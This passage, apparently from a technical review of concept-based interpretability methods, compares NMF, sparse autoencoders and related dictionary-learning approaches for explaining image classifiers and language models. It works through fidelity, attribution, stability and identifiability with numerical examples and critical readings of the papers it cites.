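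The steering test is more relevant to what the model does. Shafran and colleagues gave the model the words "I think that", added a concept direction to its activations, and let it continue. They tried seven strengths and both signs, with eight continuations each. A language model gave the text two grades from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for fluency. They kept the best setting for each concept. Semi-NMF did better than sparse autoencoders in every layer tested, and often matched or beat difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation of neutral sentences from that of sentences about the concept.

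Steering worked poorly in absolute terms. The combined score for Llama was 0.10 out of a possible 2 in the first layer and peaked at 0.45 in layer 23. The researchers acknowledge that the autoencoders trained on the same 200 sentences were hard to train, so the public autoencoders and difference-in-means are better comparisons. In later layers, the researchers also named each direction after the output tokens it most promotes or suppresses when mapped directly to the vocabulary. Steering towards a name chosen that way is easier than steering towards one chosen from the inputs, although every method had the same advantage.

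Shafran and colleagues ran an experiment on GPT-2 Large that did not rely on graders. They found some neurons common to the concepts for all seven days of the week, and others exclusive to one day. Amplifying the common neurons raised the logits of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's exclusive neurons raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the others, except that Thursday's neurons slightly raised Wednesday's logit and Saturday's slightly raised Sunday's. This is good causal evidence that the factorisation found groups of neurons with related effects, though only for one unusually tidy family of concepts.

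They also factorised the dictionary itself, so that each narrow direction is approximately a non-negative sum of broader ones. CRAFT's sub-concepts have no such link to broader concepts. In Llama, about 46% of the tokens that the narrow concepts promoted most were also among the top 50 for the broader concept, compared with 5% for unrelated pairs.

The steering and naming tests do not measure fidelity because they do not replace the activations with their reconstruction. A direction can steer the model well even if the dictionary leaves out most of what the model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes semi-NMF as competitive with sparse autoencoders in small evaluations but says that large comparisons remain limited.

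### When contributions stop adding up

One can recompute a language model's prediction in the same way as a classifier's, by replacing the activation with uWᵀ and running the remaining layers. But the output is a logit for each of tens of thousands of tokens, so agreement on the top token is little evidence that the other logits match. If the model generates a longer text, one changed token also changes the input for every later prediction.

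Splitting the prediction among concepts is harder, as it is with any nonlinear head. For a factorised MLP, additivity survives one step. If M is the matrix of the MLP's second layer, the output added to the residual stream is approximately

u₁(w₁M) + u₂(w₂M) + … + u_r(w_rM),

plus a constant if the layer has a bias. Later blocks then apply attention and further nonlinear layers to the sum. Even a cut after the last block usually leaves a normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the final linear map.

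Suppose concept 1 adds (3, 0) to an otherwise empty residual stream, concept 2 adds (0, 4), and the model divides the sum, (3, 4), by its length, 5. If a token's logit equals channel 1 of the result, it is 3/5 = 0.6. Without concept 2 the logit would be 3/3 = 1, and without concept 1 it would be 0. If we measure a concept's contribution by how much the logit falls when we remove the concept, concept 1 contributes 0.6 and concept 2 contributes −0.4, although concept 2 adds nothing to channel 1. The contributions sum to 0.2 rather than to the logit, 0.6.

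### Recomputed predictions in ClassifSAE

Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, tested recomputation and removal on seven language models with 110 million to 8 billion parameters. The models classified news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and the sentiment of tweets. In the models that predict the next token, the researchers explained the hidden state (the residual-stream activation) after the second-to-last block, at the token just before the answer.

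ClassifSAE is a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary can contain negative entries. It is trained together with a small linear classifier that predicts the language model's own label from a subset of the concept strengths, which pushes the concepts relevant to the task into that subset. A penalty discourages any concept from being active in more than 10% of sentences. In the tests, all strengths outside the subset are set to zero, the linear decoder rebuilds the activation, and the rest of the language model runs on the result.

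They compared it with four methods, each limited to 20 concepts. ICA finds statistically independent directions. ConceptSHAP, by Yeh and colleagues, trains a function between the concepts and the layer. HI-Concept extends ConceptSHAP by rewarding concepts whose removal changes the prediction. The fourth is an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The table averages each model's results over the four tasks, then gives the range across the seven models. "Label changes" is the share of sentences activating a given concept for which removing that concept changes the predicted label. Coherence is how similar the sentences that activate a concept are, as measured with a separate text model.

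| Method | Label agreement | Label changes | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 93.6–99.8% | 2.4–3.7% | 0.01–0.06 |
| ConceptSHAP | 89.2–98.0% | 0.5–6.6% | 0.19–0.39 |
| HI-Concept | 98.3–99.7% | 7.3–33.8% | 0.06–0.20 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 88.9–98.5% | 2.0–16.0% | 0.06–0.31 |
| ClassifSAE | 95.9–98.4% | 9.9–17.6% | 0.35–0.47 |

Label agreement is high throughout, but high agreement is easier to reach with only two to four classes. If the other tokens keep their original activations, the last block's attention can also raise agreement by recovering information that the concepts missed. ICA has some of the best agreement but by far the worst coherence, so its concepts reproduce the classifier's predictions while meaning little to a person. Its high agreement is expected because ICA with 20 components, as usually computed, spans the same space as PCA and so gives the same reconstruction.

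HI-Concept usually causes the most label changes, as expected, because it is trained to cause them. Le Bail and colleagues place ClassifSAE second, but the order of the leading methods varies by model. On Llama 3.1 8B, ClassifSAE is first with 17.6%, and HI-Concept has 7.3%, behind the ordinary autoencoder. On Mistral 7B, the ordinary autoencoder narrowly beats ClassifSAE.

ClassifSAE leads in coherence by a wide margin on six of the seven models, but on Llama it scores 0.37 and ConceptSHAP scores 0.39. The coherence measure favours concepts tied to a subject. Most text models represent sentences about cybersecurity similarly, but they may not do so for complaints about a film, a phone and an airline, even if those complaints share a tone that the classifier relies on.

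The ClassifSAE paper cites COCKATIEL but doesn't include it, or any other form of NMF, in its comparison. ClassifSAE trains faster than ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept, which repeatedly run the language model's remaining layers. On the news task with Llama, training took 14 minutes, compared with 46 for ConceptSHAP and 84 for HI-Concept.

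## Factorisation as dictionary learning, 2023 to 2025

ACE groups activations into clusters, ICE and CRAFT factorise them with NMF, and ClassifSAE trains a small network on them. In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues showed that such methods share a first step. Each looks for strengths U and a dictionary W that minimise

‖A − UWᵀ‖²_F,

and they differ in the constraints they put on U and W. This is known as dictionary learning.

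| Method | Constraint | Resulting concept row |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | each row of U has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere | names one concept, with no strength |
| PCA | WᵀW = I (perpendicular directions of length 1) | usually a nonzero number for every concept, with either sign |
| NMF | U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0 | positive numbers and some zeros |
| Sparse autoencoder | U = ψ(A), with at most K nonzero strengths per row | a few active concepts, computed by a trained encoder ψ |

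With the running dictionary as its cluster centres, k-means assigns the activation (1.9, 0.9, 1.7) to the closest centre, (2, 0, 1). The activation's row becomes (1, 0), which leaves out the second concept. An activation twice as large would get the same row.

Requiring PCA's directions to be perpendicular doesn't worsen the fit, because any r directions can be replaced by perpendicular ones that span the same space. But the concept strengths can be negative, and so can the reconstructed activations. Fel and colleagues also object that PCA finds directions of variation, and so may miss a dog's head that appears in every picture of a dog, but this is a problem only if one subtracts the average activation first. Without that subtraction, as in the formula above, the first direction usually lies close to the average and captures what all the pictures share.

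NMF is a compromise between the two. If one also required the columns of U to be perpendicular, no input could contain two concepts, because non-negative columns are perpendicular only if they are never positive in the same row. The result would be close to k-means. (Fel and colleagues put this extra constraint on the dictionary, where it would stop concepts from sharing channels.)

A sparse autoencoder computes each concept row in one pass through its encoder, whereas the other methods solve for the row that fits best. Its dictionary can also have more directions than the layer has channels.

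### Singular vectors ranked by their effect

Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition*, solved the PCA problem without subtracting the average. Singular value decomposition orders directions by how much of the activations they account for, which need not match their effect on the prediction. They therefore ranked direction j for class k by

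average over inputs of u_j × (∇h_k(a) · w_j),

where u_j = a · w_j is the strength. For a linear head, this is the concept's average contribution to the logit, as in ICE. They then compared each direction's value for the class with its values for other classes. Because the strengths can have either sign, a direction that adds 3 to the logit in half the pictures and subtracts 3 in the other half has an average of zero, although it matters in every picture.

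They applied this to a deep layer of Inception V3, an image classifier, using 1% of ImageNet's training images. The top direction for "zebra" corresponded to the coat, and the one for "police van" to tyres and graphics on the van. Thirty participants picked the odd one out of five image segments 88% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The evidence that the classifier relies on these concepts is weaker. Covering the pixels where the top concept was strongest degraded performance on about 400 of the 1,000 classes, and doing this for five concepts degraded it on 962. But each concept's mask covers a fifth of the values in its map, so five masks could hide most of a picture. Repeating the test with five random directions would help show whether the choice of concepts matters.

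Graziani and colleagues also used the directions to flag unusual pictures. They flagged 22% of 1,000 validation pictures, and the classifier was right on 73% of those, compared with 78% of the rest. This gap could be due to chance, because only about 220 pictures were flagged.

### Comparing three factorisations

Fel and colleagues compared PCA, k-means and NMF on the penultimate layer of three classifiers and averaged the results over 10 ImageNet classes. They used 16,000 images per class, presumably crops, since ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class. The table shows the results for ResNet-50. Lower is better in every row except the second.

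| Measure | PCA | NMF | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Share of zero strengths | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Instability | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Distance between distributions | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Distance from real activations | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The relative error compares the size of the residual with that of the activations. If it is a ratio of lengths, NMF's 0.57 means that the residual accounts for about a third of the squared length of the activations. PCA necessarily had the lowest error on all three networks, and NMF's error was two or three hundredths higher.

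The second row measures sparsity. Fel and colleagues describe it as the share of nonzero strengths, but the numbers are shares of zeros. K-means uses one concept per input, so its 95% zeros implies 20 concepts in total. NMF used an average of about 11 of the 20 per input on ResNet-50, and six or seven on EfficientNetV2 and MobileNetV2.

To measure instability, they repeated each factorisation on different sets of 1,000 images, matched the directions from different runs one to one, and computed the cosine similarity of each pair. The cosine is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones. Lower scores are better, so the score is apparently one minus the average cosine.

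The last two measures test whether reconstructions resemble real activations. The first, which Fel and colleagues call FID, is the smallest average distance the original activations would have to be moved to reproduce the distribution of the reconstructions. The second, their out-of-distribution score, depends on how far a reconstruction is from the nearest real activations. If every picture were reconstructed as the same typical activation, the out-of-distribution score would be good but the FID would be bad, because the reconstructions would be close to real activations but lack their variety.

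Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF strikes the best balance. Their results on EfficientNetV2 support this, with a distance between distributions of 0.38 for NMF, 0.46 for k-means and 0.47 for PCA. On ResNet-50, though, NMF only tied with k-means on the last two measures, and PCA reproduced the distribution better than NMF did. None of the five measures uses the classifier's head, so the comparison doesn't show which method best preserves the predictions. It also leaves out sparse autoencoders, which the paper illustrates only with example pictures.

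### Importance as attribution

A factorisation may include grass because grass helps to reconstruct pictures of St Bernards, even if the classifier ignores it. A second step must therefore estimate each concept's importance to the classifier. Fel and colleagues observe that once the dictionary is fixed, h(uWᵀ) is a function of only r numbers. One can then apply any attribution method, a rule that divides responsibility for an output among the inputs. Researchers had already developed many of these for pixels. TCAV's derivative and CRAFT's Sobol index are two that apply to concepts, and Fel and colleagues added seven more.

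For a linear head, we can work out what most of them measure. Let q_j = (WᵀH)_jk be the weight of concept j for class k, so the concept's contribution is c_j = u_jq_j.

- The gradient with respect to u_j is q_j everywhere. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input and also gives q_j. VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients, which is zero.
- Gradient × input and occlusion are the "strength × derivative" and "concept removed" rules from the discussion of ICE. Both give c_j.
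- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from zero to u and multiplies the average by the strength. The gradient is constant, so the result is again c_j.
- RISE averages the output over random masks that leave concept j intact. The other masks average 0.5, so the result is b_k + ½(c₁ + … + c_r) + ½c_j.

Suppose the strengths are (3, 1, 0.5), the weights are (1, −2, 2), and the bias is zero. The contributions are then (3, −2, 1), the same as in an earlier example.

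| Method | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| RISE | 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.07 |

The gradient ranks concept 3 first, although concept 1 contributes three times as much.

### Which rankings are optimal

Fel and colleagues use matroid theory to prove that gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE are optimal for concept insertion and deletion at the penultimate layer. With a linear head, deleting a set of concepts lowers the logit by the sum of their contributions. Deleting concepts in descending order of contribution therefore gives the lowest possible logit for any number of deletions. Similarly, inserting them in that order gives the highest possible logit for any number of insertions.

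Any method that gives the same order as the contributions is therefore optimal. The total Sobol index gives this order when every contribution is positive, but may not when some are negative.

The second theorem concerns μFidelity, which removes random sets of concepts, all of the same size, and correlates the drop in the logit with the summed importance of the removed concepts. The correlation depends on the importance values as well as their order. It is 1 whenever each concept's importance is a fixed positive multiple of its contribution plus a constant, as it is for the same four methods. In the three-concept example, removing one concept at a time gives 0.80 for the gradient and 0.52 for the Sobol index.

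Both theorems assume that the head is linear, that removing a concept means setting its strength to zero, and that the score is a logit. The last assumption matters because the best deletion order for a logit may not be the best for a probability. Suppose concept 1 adds 2 to the logits of both A and B, and concept 2 adds 1 to A only. Deleting concept 1 first lowers A's logit more, from 3 to 1, but A still leads B by 1, so its probability stays at 73%. Deleting concept 2 first removes the lead and lowers the probability to 50%.

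The theorems hold for any dictionary, including a random one, so optimal importance scores are not evidence that the concepts are good. The theorems also confirm that CRAFT's random masks have no advantage on these tests at the penultimate layer. They do not guarantee optimal scores at earlier layers. When Fel and colleagues tested eight importance methods at several depths of ResNet-50, the methods generally scored better towards the end of the network.

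Importance scores for single pictures also allow pictures to be grouped by their most important concept. Fel and colleagues define a concept's prevalence as the share of pictures in which it ranks first, and its reliability as the classifier's accuracy on those pictures. For "lemon", peel texture ranked first in 90% of pictures. A pile of round, yellow objects had a reliability of only 40%, but it can have ranked first in at most 10% of pictures. The peel concept may also explain why the classifier labelled an orange as a lemon.

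### Two dictionaries with the same predictions

Suppose two inputs have the concept rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) in the running dictionary, whose directions are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1). Their reconstructions are (2, 1, 1.5) and (1, 2, 1.5). If these reconstructions are used as the directions of a new dictionary, the concept rows become (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| | First dictionary | Second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
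| Direction 1 | (2, 0, 1) | (2, 1, 1.5) |
| Direction 2 | (0, 2, 1) | (1, 2, 1.5) |
| Row of input 1 | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| Row of input 2 | (0.5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Reconstruction of input 1 | (2, 1, 1.5) | (2, 1, 1.5) |
| Reconstruction of input 2 | (1, 2, 1.5) | (1, 2, 1.5) |

Both dictionaries are non-negative and give identical reconstructions, so every head, linear or not, gives the same output for both, and every measure of fidelity is the same. But the explanations differ. Input 1 has a logit of 1.5 for class B. In the first dictionary, concept 1 contributes 1 of this and concept 2 contributes 0.5, whereas in the second, concept 1 contributes all of it. Concept 2 adds nothing to the class A logit in the first dictionary, but adds 1 per unit in the second.

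In general, for any invertible r × r matrix Q,

UWᵀ = (UQ)(Q⁻¹Wᵀ).

PCA restricts Q by requiring perpendicular directions, while NMF allows any Q that keeps both factors non-negative. In the example, Q⁻¹ has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1).

Preferring fewer active concepts would mean choosing the second dictionary, even if the network had actually combined the concepts of the first. The instability score would also differ little between them. The cosine between each direction's old and new versions is 0.91, so the score for these two dictionaries would be 0.09, lower than the 0.14 that NMF scored on ResNet-50. The cosine between non-negative directions is never negative, and a large shared component brings it close to 1. Two dictionaries can therefore give different explanations even when the instability score is low.

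### When NMF has only one solution

*On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) calls a factorisation identifiable if all solutions are the same apart from the order and scale of the concepts, since these can always be changed.

A simple sufficient condition is that both factors are separable. For U, this means that each concept has at least one input that contains only that concept, and for W, that each concept has a channel that no other concept uses. The condition on U comes from the analysis of images with many colour bands, where it is known as the pure-pixel assumption, according to *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025).

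The running dictionary is separable because only concept 1 uses channel 1 and only concept 2 uses channel 2, but the two inputs are not separable because each contains both concepts. Adding an input with activation (2, 0, 1) would rule out the second dictionary, which could reproduce it only by using a negative strength (4/3 and −2/3). If an input with activation (0, 2, 1) were also added, the first dictionary would be the only exact solution with two concepts.

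A weaker condition also suffices. A factor is "sufficiently scattered" if non-negative combinations of its rows include every non-negative vector x that satisfies

x₁ + x₂ + … + x_r ≥ √(r − 1) ‖x‖,

and if it also meets a mild technical requirement. According to a theorem in *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024), an exact factorisation is unique, apart from order and scale, if both factors are sufficiently scattered and r equals the rank of A.

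With two concepts, every non-negative vector satisfies the inequality, so the condition is the same as separability. With three concepts, the row (3, 1, 0) and its five reorderings meet the condition, although none of these rows contains only one concept. Each concept must still be absent from some inputs, which *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) describes geometrically as the rows touching every face of the region of non-negative vectors.

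These conditions are hard to meet. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) calls separability of both factors a strong condition that most data sets fail. The theorem also applies only to exact factorisations, whereas factorising network activations leaves a large residual. The theorem still suggests an advantage to using crops or grid positions as rows instead of whole photographs, because a small region is more likely to show grass without a dog.

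*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) replaces non-negativity with other assumptions. If the true concepts are statistically independent, independent component analysis can recover them. Dependence is more realistic, since a picture with wheels usually contains other parts of a vehicle. For dependent concepts, the paper proposes two criteria and proves that they recover the true concepts up to order and scale.

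Even a unique factorisation may not contain the concepts the classifier uses, because NMF ignores the head.

### Concept cones

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, describe a dictionary by everything it can reconstruct with non-negative strengths:

C_W = {uWᵀ : u ≥ 0}.

This set is a cone with its tip at zero and the concept directions along its edges or inside it. In the running example, the second dictionary's directions lie inside the first dictionary's cone, but (2, 0, 1) lies outside the second dictionary's cone. Both cones contain the two activations, so both dictionaries reconstruct them perfectly.

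PCA allows negative strengths, so its reconstructions fill a flat space that extends in both directions. Rocchi and colleagues include PCA in their list of methods but say that all the methods on it have non-negative strengths.

They use cones to compare sparse autoencoders with concept bottleneck models, classifiers trained to predict human-labelled concepts and then predict the class from those concepts. They argue that if an autoencoder has found meaningful concepts, its cone should contain, or nearly contain, the directions of the human-labelled concepts. Coverage measures how much of the squared length of those directions the autoencoder's cone can reproduce, with a penalty that favours using few concepts.

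Coverage failed a basic check, because an autoencoder with random weights scored higher than a trained one, by 0.87 to 0.17 on a ResNet-50 and ImageNet. Random directions spread out widely, so their cone contains nearly anything. Another measure is how well a linear map predicts the strengths of the labelled concepts from those of the autoencoder's concepts, and it did favour the trained autoencoder, by 0.71 to 0.32. Rocchi and colleagues conclude that one should never rely on coverage alone.

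Coverage has been cited as evidence that some autoencoders find a broader range of concepts. On bird pictures, two types of autoencoder scored 0.73, compared with 0.25 for a third. But a random autoencoder of the third type scored 0.65 on the same pictures, so higher coverage is weak evidence of better concepts.

The cone picture also assumes that each concept is a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes autoencoders in terms of cones too, but examines how well they represent concepts that form a continuous, possibly curved family.

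### Archetypal autoencoders and the dispute over stability

Sparse autoencoders often learn different dictionaries when one trains them again with another random seed. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to prevent this by borrowing a constraint from archetypal analysis, a method that Cutler and Breiman introduced in 1994. As in convex NMF, each direction must be a weighted average of data points. Their relaxed version, RA-SAE, uses the dictionary

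Wᵀ = GC + Λ.

The rows of C are 32,000 k-means cluster centres, which stand in for the full data. G contains the averaging weights, as in convex NMF, and a parameter δ limits the size of the correction Λ. The encoder is standard.

They compared the methods on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, using dictionaries of 2,000 concepts with about 90% of the strengths at zero. R² is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. Stability is the average cosine similarity between matched directions from runs with different seeds.

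| Method | R² | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with a sparsity penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK autoencoder, which keeps the K largest strengths | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| RA-SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

RA-SAE seems to combine the accuracy of autoencoders with the stability of factorisation. A stability of about 0.5 is an average, so it could mean that half the concepts reappear and the rest are new, as Fel and colleagues interpret it, or that every direction has turned by 60 degrees.

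Brzozowski and Chung (*Ablating Archetypes*, 2026) attribute RA-SAE's stability to its starting point. Every run begins with the same cluster centres as its dictionary, so the distance between runs is zero before training. They gave an ordinary TopK autoencoder the same start and measured the average cosine distance between runs, where a lower distance means more stable.

| Autoencoder | Distance, DINOv2 | R², DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160m | R², Pythia-160m |
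|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, cluster-centre start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The ordinary autoencoder was the most stable when it started from the cluster centres. In a separate experiment on Pythia-160m, a small language model, Brzozowski and Chung started the archetypal version from random weights G. The distance between its runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 during training, compared with 0.17 for an ordinary TopK autoencoder with a random start, so the constraint slowed convergence.

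Brzozowski and Chung also found that the cluster centres share a large average component, which raises the cosine between any two of them. On DINOv2, the mean cosine was 0.30 before they subtracted the average activation and about zero afterwards. Fel and colleagues say they standardised the activations, which would have removed the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

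This is strong evidence that the reported stability doesn't come from the constraint in these settings. But the experiments were small: the vision test used only pictures of rabbits, and the language test used a single layer of one model. A similar problem may affect the factorisation methods. In the semi-NMF dictionary, a single direction accounts for about a fifth of the total squared length of all 2,000 concept directions, compared with less than 1% for TopK. Such a common component makes close matches easier to find.

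Brzozowski and Chung don't dispute that archetypal dictionaries may have other advantages. Fel and colleagues tested how well the concept directions align with the head's weights by averaging, across classes, the cosine between each class's weights and its best-aligned concept. On ResNet-50 with about 32,000 concepts, the average was 0.62 for RA-SAE and 0.31 for TopK. The cluster centres may explain this result too, because many of them are probably close to class averages, which tend to align with the class weights in a trained classifier.

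Another test used collages of four objects from a known set to check whether a single concept could indicate the presence of each object. On DINOv2, the strict archetypal version, without Λ, was right 95% of the time, compared with 83% for semi-NMF and 81% for TopK. With sets of 9 to 20 objects, always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, so the other methods did little better than that. Averaging data points can't fully explain the archetypal version's lead, because convex NMF has the same constraint and scored only 76%.

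### Dictionary size and the fit for each input

A dictionary's size also affects its stability. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of the directions in autoencoders with 512 concepts had a match in a run with another seed, but only 54.5% did with 32,768 concepts. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93.3% for an autoencoder with 15 concepts. NMF explanations typically have 10 to 25 concepts per class, so comparing them with autoencoders that have thousands would exaggerate NMF's advantage in stability.

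NMF also varies between seeds. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) ran it five times per model on a range of vision models and scored how well each concept recurred, adjusting for chance. The median over 8,100 concepts was 0.84, but the scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.995. An average can therefore hide concepts that depend on the seed, and the importance scores from one run don't identify them.

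*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) made autoencoders more like factorisation by removing the encoder. For each input, the method finds the non-negative strengths that best fit the activation, with a penalty that keeps most of them at zero. It then refits the active strengths without the penalty, to undo the shrinkage the penalty caused. A further term discourages similar directions from being active together.

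The first test of the encoder's role used artificial data with a known dictionary. With 3,072 concepts, the strengths from a standard autoencoder's encoder had a correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. Fitting the strengths to each input while keeping the learned dictionary fixed, as NNLS does when one applies an NMF dictionary to a new picture, raised the correlation to 0.98. The encoder had therefore introduced errors that the slower fit avoided.

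On two vision and two language models, the average cosine similarity between matched directions from different seeds was 0.84. This is 17.6% above the average of six types of autoencoder but only 1.9% above the best of them. The consistency of the strengths improved more, to 13.3% above the best alternative. However, training is slower, and Choi and colleagues tested only relatively small models.

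Neither Choi and colleagues nor Rocchi and colleagues included NMF in their experiments. *Archetypal SAE* compared factorisation with autoencoders at the same dictionary size, but it measured the error in the activations, not whether the classifier's predictions stayed the same.

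## New classifiers and other outputs computed from concept rows, 2022 to 2025

ICE and CRAFT compute class scores from concept strengths by multiplying the strengths by Wᵀ and running the classifier's own head on the result. Other researchers have trained a new classifier on the concept strengths, or rebuilt the network so that every prediction passes through the concepts. These three approaches explain different models.

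| Computation | Source of the class scores | Model it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Original head on the reconstruction | h(uWᵀ), compared with h(a) | The deployed classifier, apart from the residual |
| New classifier on the concept scores | A newly trained function of the scores | The new classifier |
| Network rebuilt around the concepts | h(uWᵀ), for every prediction | The rebuilt network |

If we rebuilt the network in the running example to always use the reconstruction, the concepts would completely account for its logits. But the rebuilt network would give class A a probability of 62%, while the deployed network gives it 55%.

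A new classifier can differ even more, because it doesn't have to use the concepts the way the old head did. Like the trained function in the completeness score, it can use any pattern in the concept scores that predicts the label.

### A decision tree on concept strengths

*Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* replaces ICE's linear head with a decision tree. The method, TreeICE, factorises the last convolutional layer as ICE does and averages each concept's strengths over the image. The tree then classifies the image through a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one of these averages with a threshold. In one example, the path to the label "Canada warbler" begins with a test for a yellow body.

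The user can train the tree to imitate the original classifier's predictions or to predict the true labels. In the second case, the tree still needs the encoder to get the concept strengths of a new picture, so the researchers' statement that one can throw the original network away is true only of the head.

They tested the method on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species. They used groups of 4 to 14 species and 5 to 30 concepts, and allowed the tree up to 10 levels. The table averages the results over these settings.

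| | Accuracy | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 97.75% | – |
| ICE, with the original head's weights | 88.50% | 88.93% |
| Decision tree | 78.67% | 78.71% |

The tree therefore lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points, and ICE had already caused about half of that drop. The running example shows one reason why a tree may lose more. The head gives class A a logit of 2u₁ and class B a logit of u₁ + u₂, so it predicts A whenever u₁ is larger than u₂. A tree can only compare each strength with fixed numbers, not with the other strength, so it has to approximate the diagonal boundary u₁ = u₂ with a staircase of tests.

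With only 5 concepts, however, the tree did better. ICE's scores fell to 20% or less in some settings, while the tree's stayed above 50%. The tree can adapt to a poor dictionary during training, whereas the head's weights are fixed, so the tree's higher scores don't show that the concepts preserved more of what the original classifier used.

Seventy online participants saw either trees or ICE's linear explanations, each covering four species, and then predicted the original classifier's output for six pictures. The tree group was right 74.7% of the time and the linear group 62.8% (p = 0.02, one-tailed). The tree group was also more confident, and both groups took about the same time.

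So the less faithful explanation led to better predictions. This is less surprising given that the original classifier was right on nearly 98% of pictures. Predicting its output was therefore almost the same task as identifying the bird, and a tree resembles the identification keys in field guides. The study is decent evidence that people find trees easier to use, but weak evidence that trees helped them understand how the classifier works.

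### Selecting a few concepts for each picture

Concept bottleneck models usually require someone to list the concepts in advance. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, take the concepts from a CRAFT dictionary instead. They keep the dictionary but not the strengths. The score of concept j is the cosine similarity between its direction and the picture's activation,

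s_j = (a · w_j) / (‖a‖ ‖w_j‖).

They subtract a trained offset from each score, keep the k largest results, and set the others to zero. A new linear layer, trained on the true labels, turns the remaining scores into logits. A penalty pushes many of the layer's weights to zero.

A concept can have a positive cosine score even when its strength is zero. The activation (2, 0, 1) is exactly concept 1 of the running dictionary, and NNLS gives it the concept row (1, 0). Its cosine scores are 1 and 0.2, because direction 2 also uses channel 3. When activations and directions are non-negative, a score is zero only if the activation and the direction share no active channel. Almost every concept therefore affects almost every prediction unless a selection step removes it. Doubling the activation doubles the strengths but leaves the cosine scores unchanged.

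Schrodi and colleagues tested the model on ImageNet, bird species and scenes such as kitchens or streets. In the table, a concept counts as used if its score is nonzero and it has a nonzero weight for at least one class.

| | ImageNet | Birds | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original classifier | 80.9% | 76.7% | 53.7% |
| Accuracy, all concepts | 79.8% | 75.2% | 52.4% |
| Accuracy, selected concepts | 79.3% | 75.0% | 51.2% |
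| Concepts used per picture, with selection | 1.4% | 32.1% | 8.9% |

The new classifier loses between 1.6 and 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet it uses an average of 42 of 3,000 concepts per picture. VLG-CBM, a bottleneck model with concepts named in words, used about 3,019 per picture on ImageNet and was slightly less accurate, but it was slightly more accurate on birds and scenes.

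Bottleneck models have the known problem that they can also classify accurately using a large set of random directions. The concept scores then carry information about the class but have no individual meaning. Schrodi and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high with the discovered concepts as they lowered k, but fell quickly when they used random concepts instead. This is good evidence that the dictionary contributes to accuracy when few concepts are allowed.

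It isn't evidence that the original classifier used the concepts in the same way. As with the completeness score, the two classifiers can have similar accuracies but disagree on individual pictures. In early experiments, the researchers found that the new classifier relied too much on a single concept. They corrected this by randomly switching off concepts during training, which spread its decisions over more of them, so the number of concepts that matter for a prediction depends partly on how the classifier was trained.

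A replacement classifier has the advantage that it can be edited, though the edits don't change the original classifier. The researchers gave a multimodal language model (GPT-4o) a misclassified picture with its main concepts and their contributions, and asked for changes to the new layer's weights. They scaled these changes down to protect other predictions. The edits corrected three example errors, including a flamingo labelled as a goose, and each raised ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.006 percentage points, or three pictures in 50,000.

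### Contributions that sum exactly to the logit

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, changed the network itself. In a nonlinear head, contributions may fail to add up because of biases and thresholds. FaCT uses B-cos layers, which have no biases. For a unit with a weight vector v of length 1 and an input a, the output is

(v · a) × |cos(v, a)|^(B−1),

where B is a constant that the designer chooses. The cosine factor shrinks the output when the input points away from v. For any particular input, this factor is just a number, so the output is a weighted sum of the input's entries. The same holds for a whole chain of such layers, with weights that change from one input to the next.

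The researchers insert a sparse autoencoder, also without biases, after one layer and pass only its reconstruction to the later layers. Each logit is then exactly a weighted sum of concept strengths, even if the autoencoder follows an early layer. The same argument applies to the layers before the autoencoder, so each concept's strength can be divided among the pixels.

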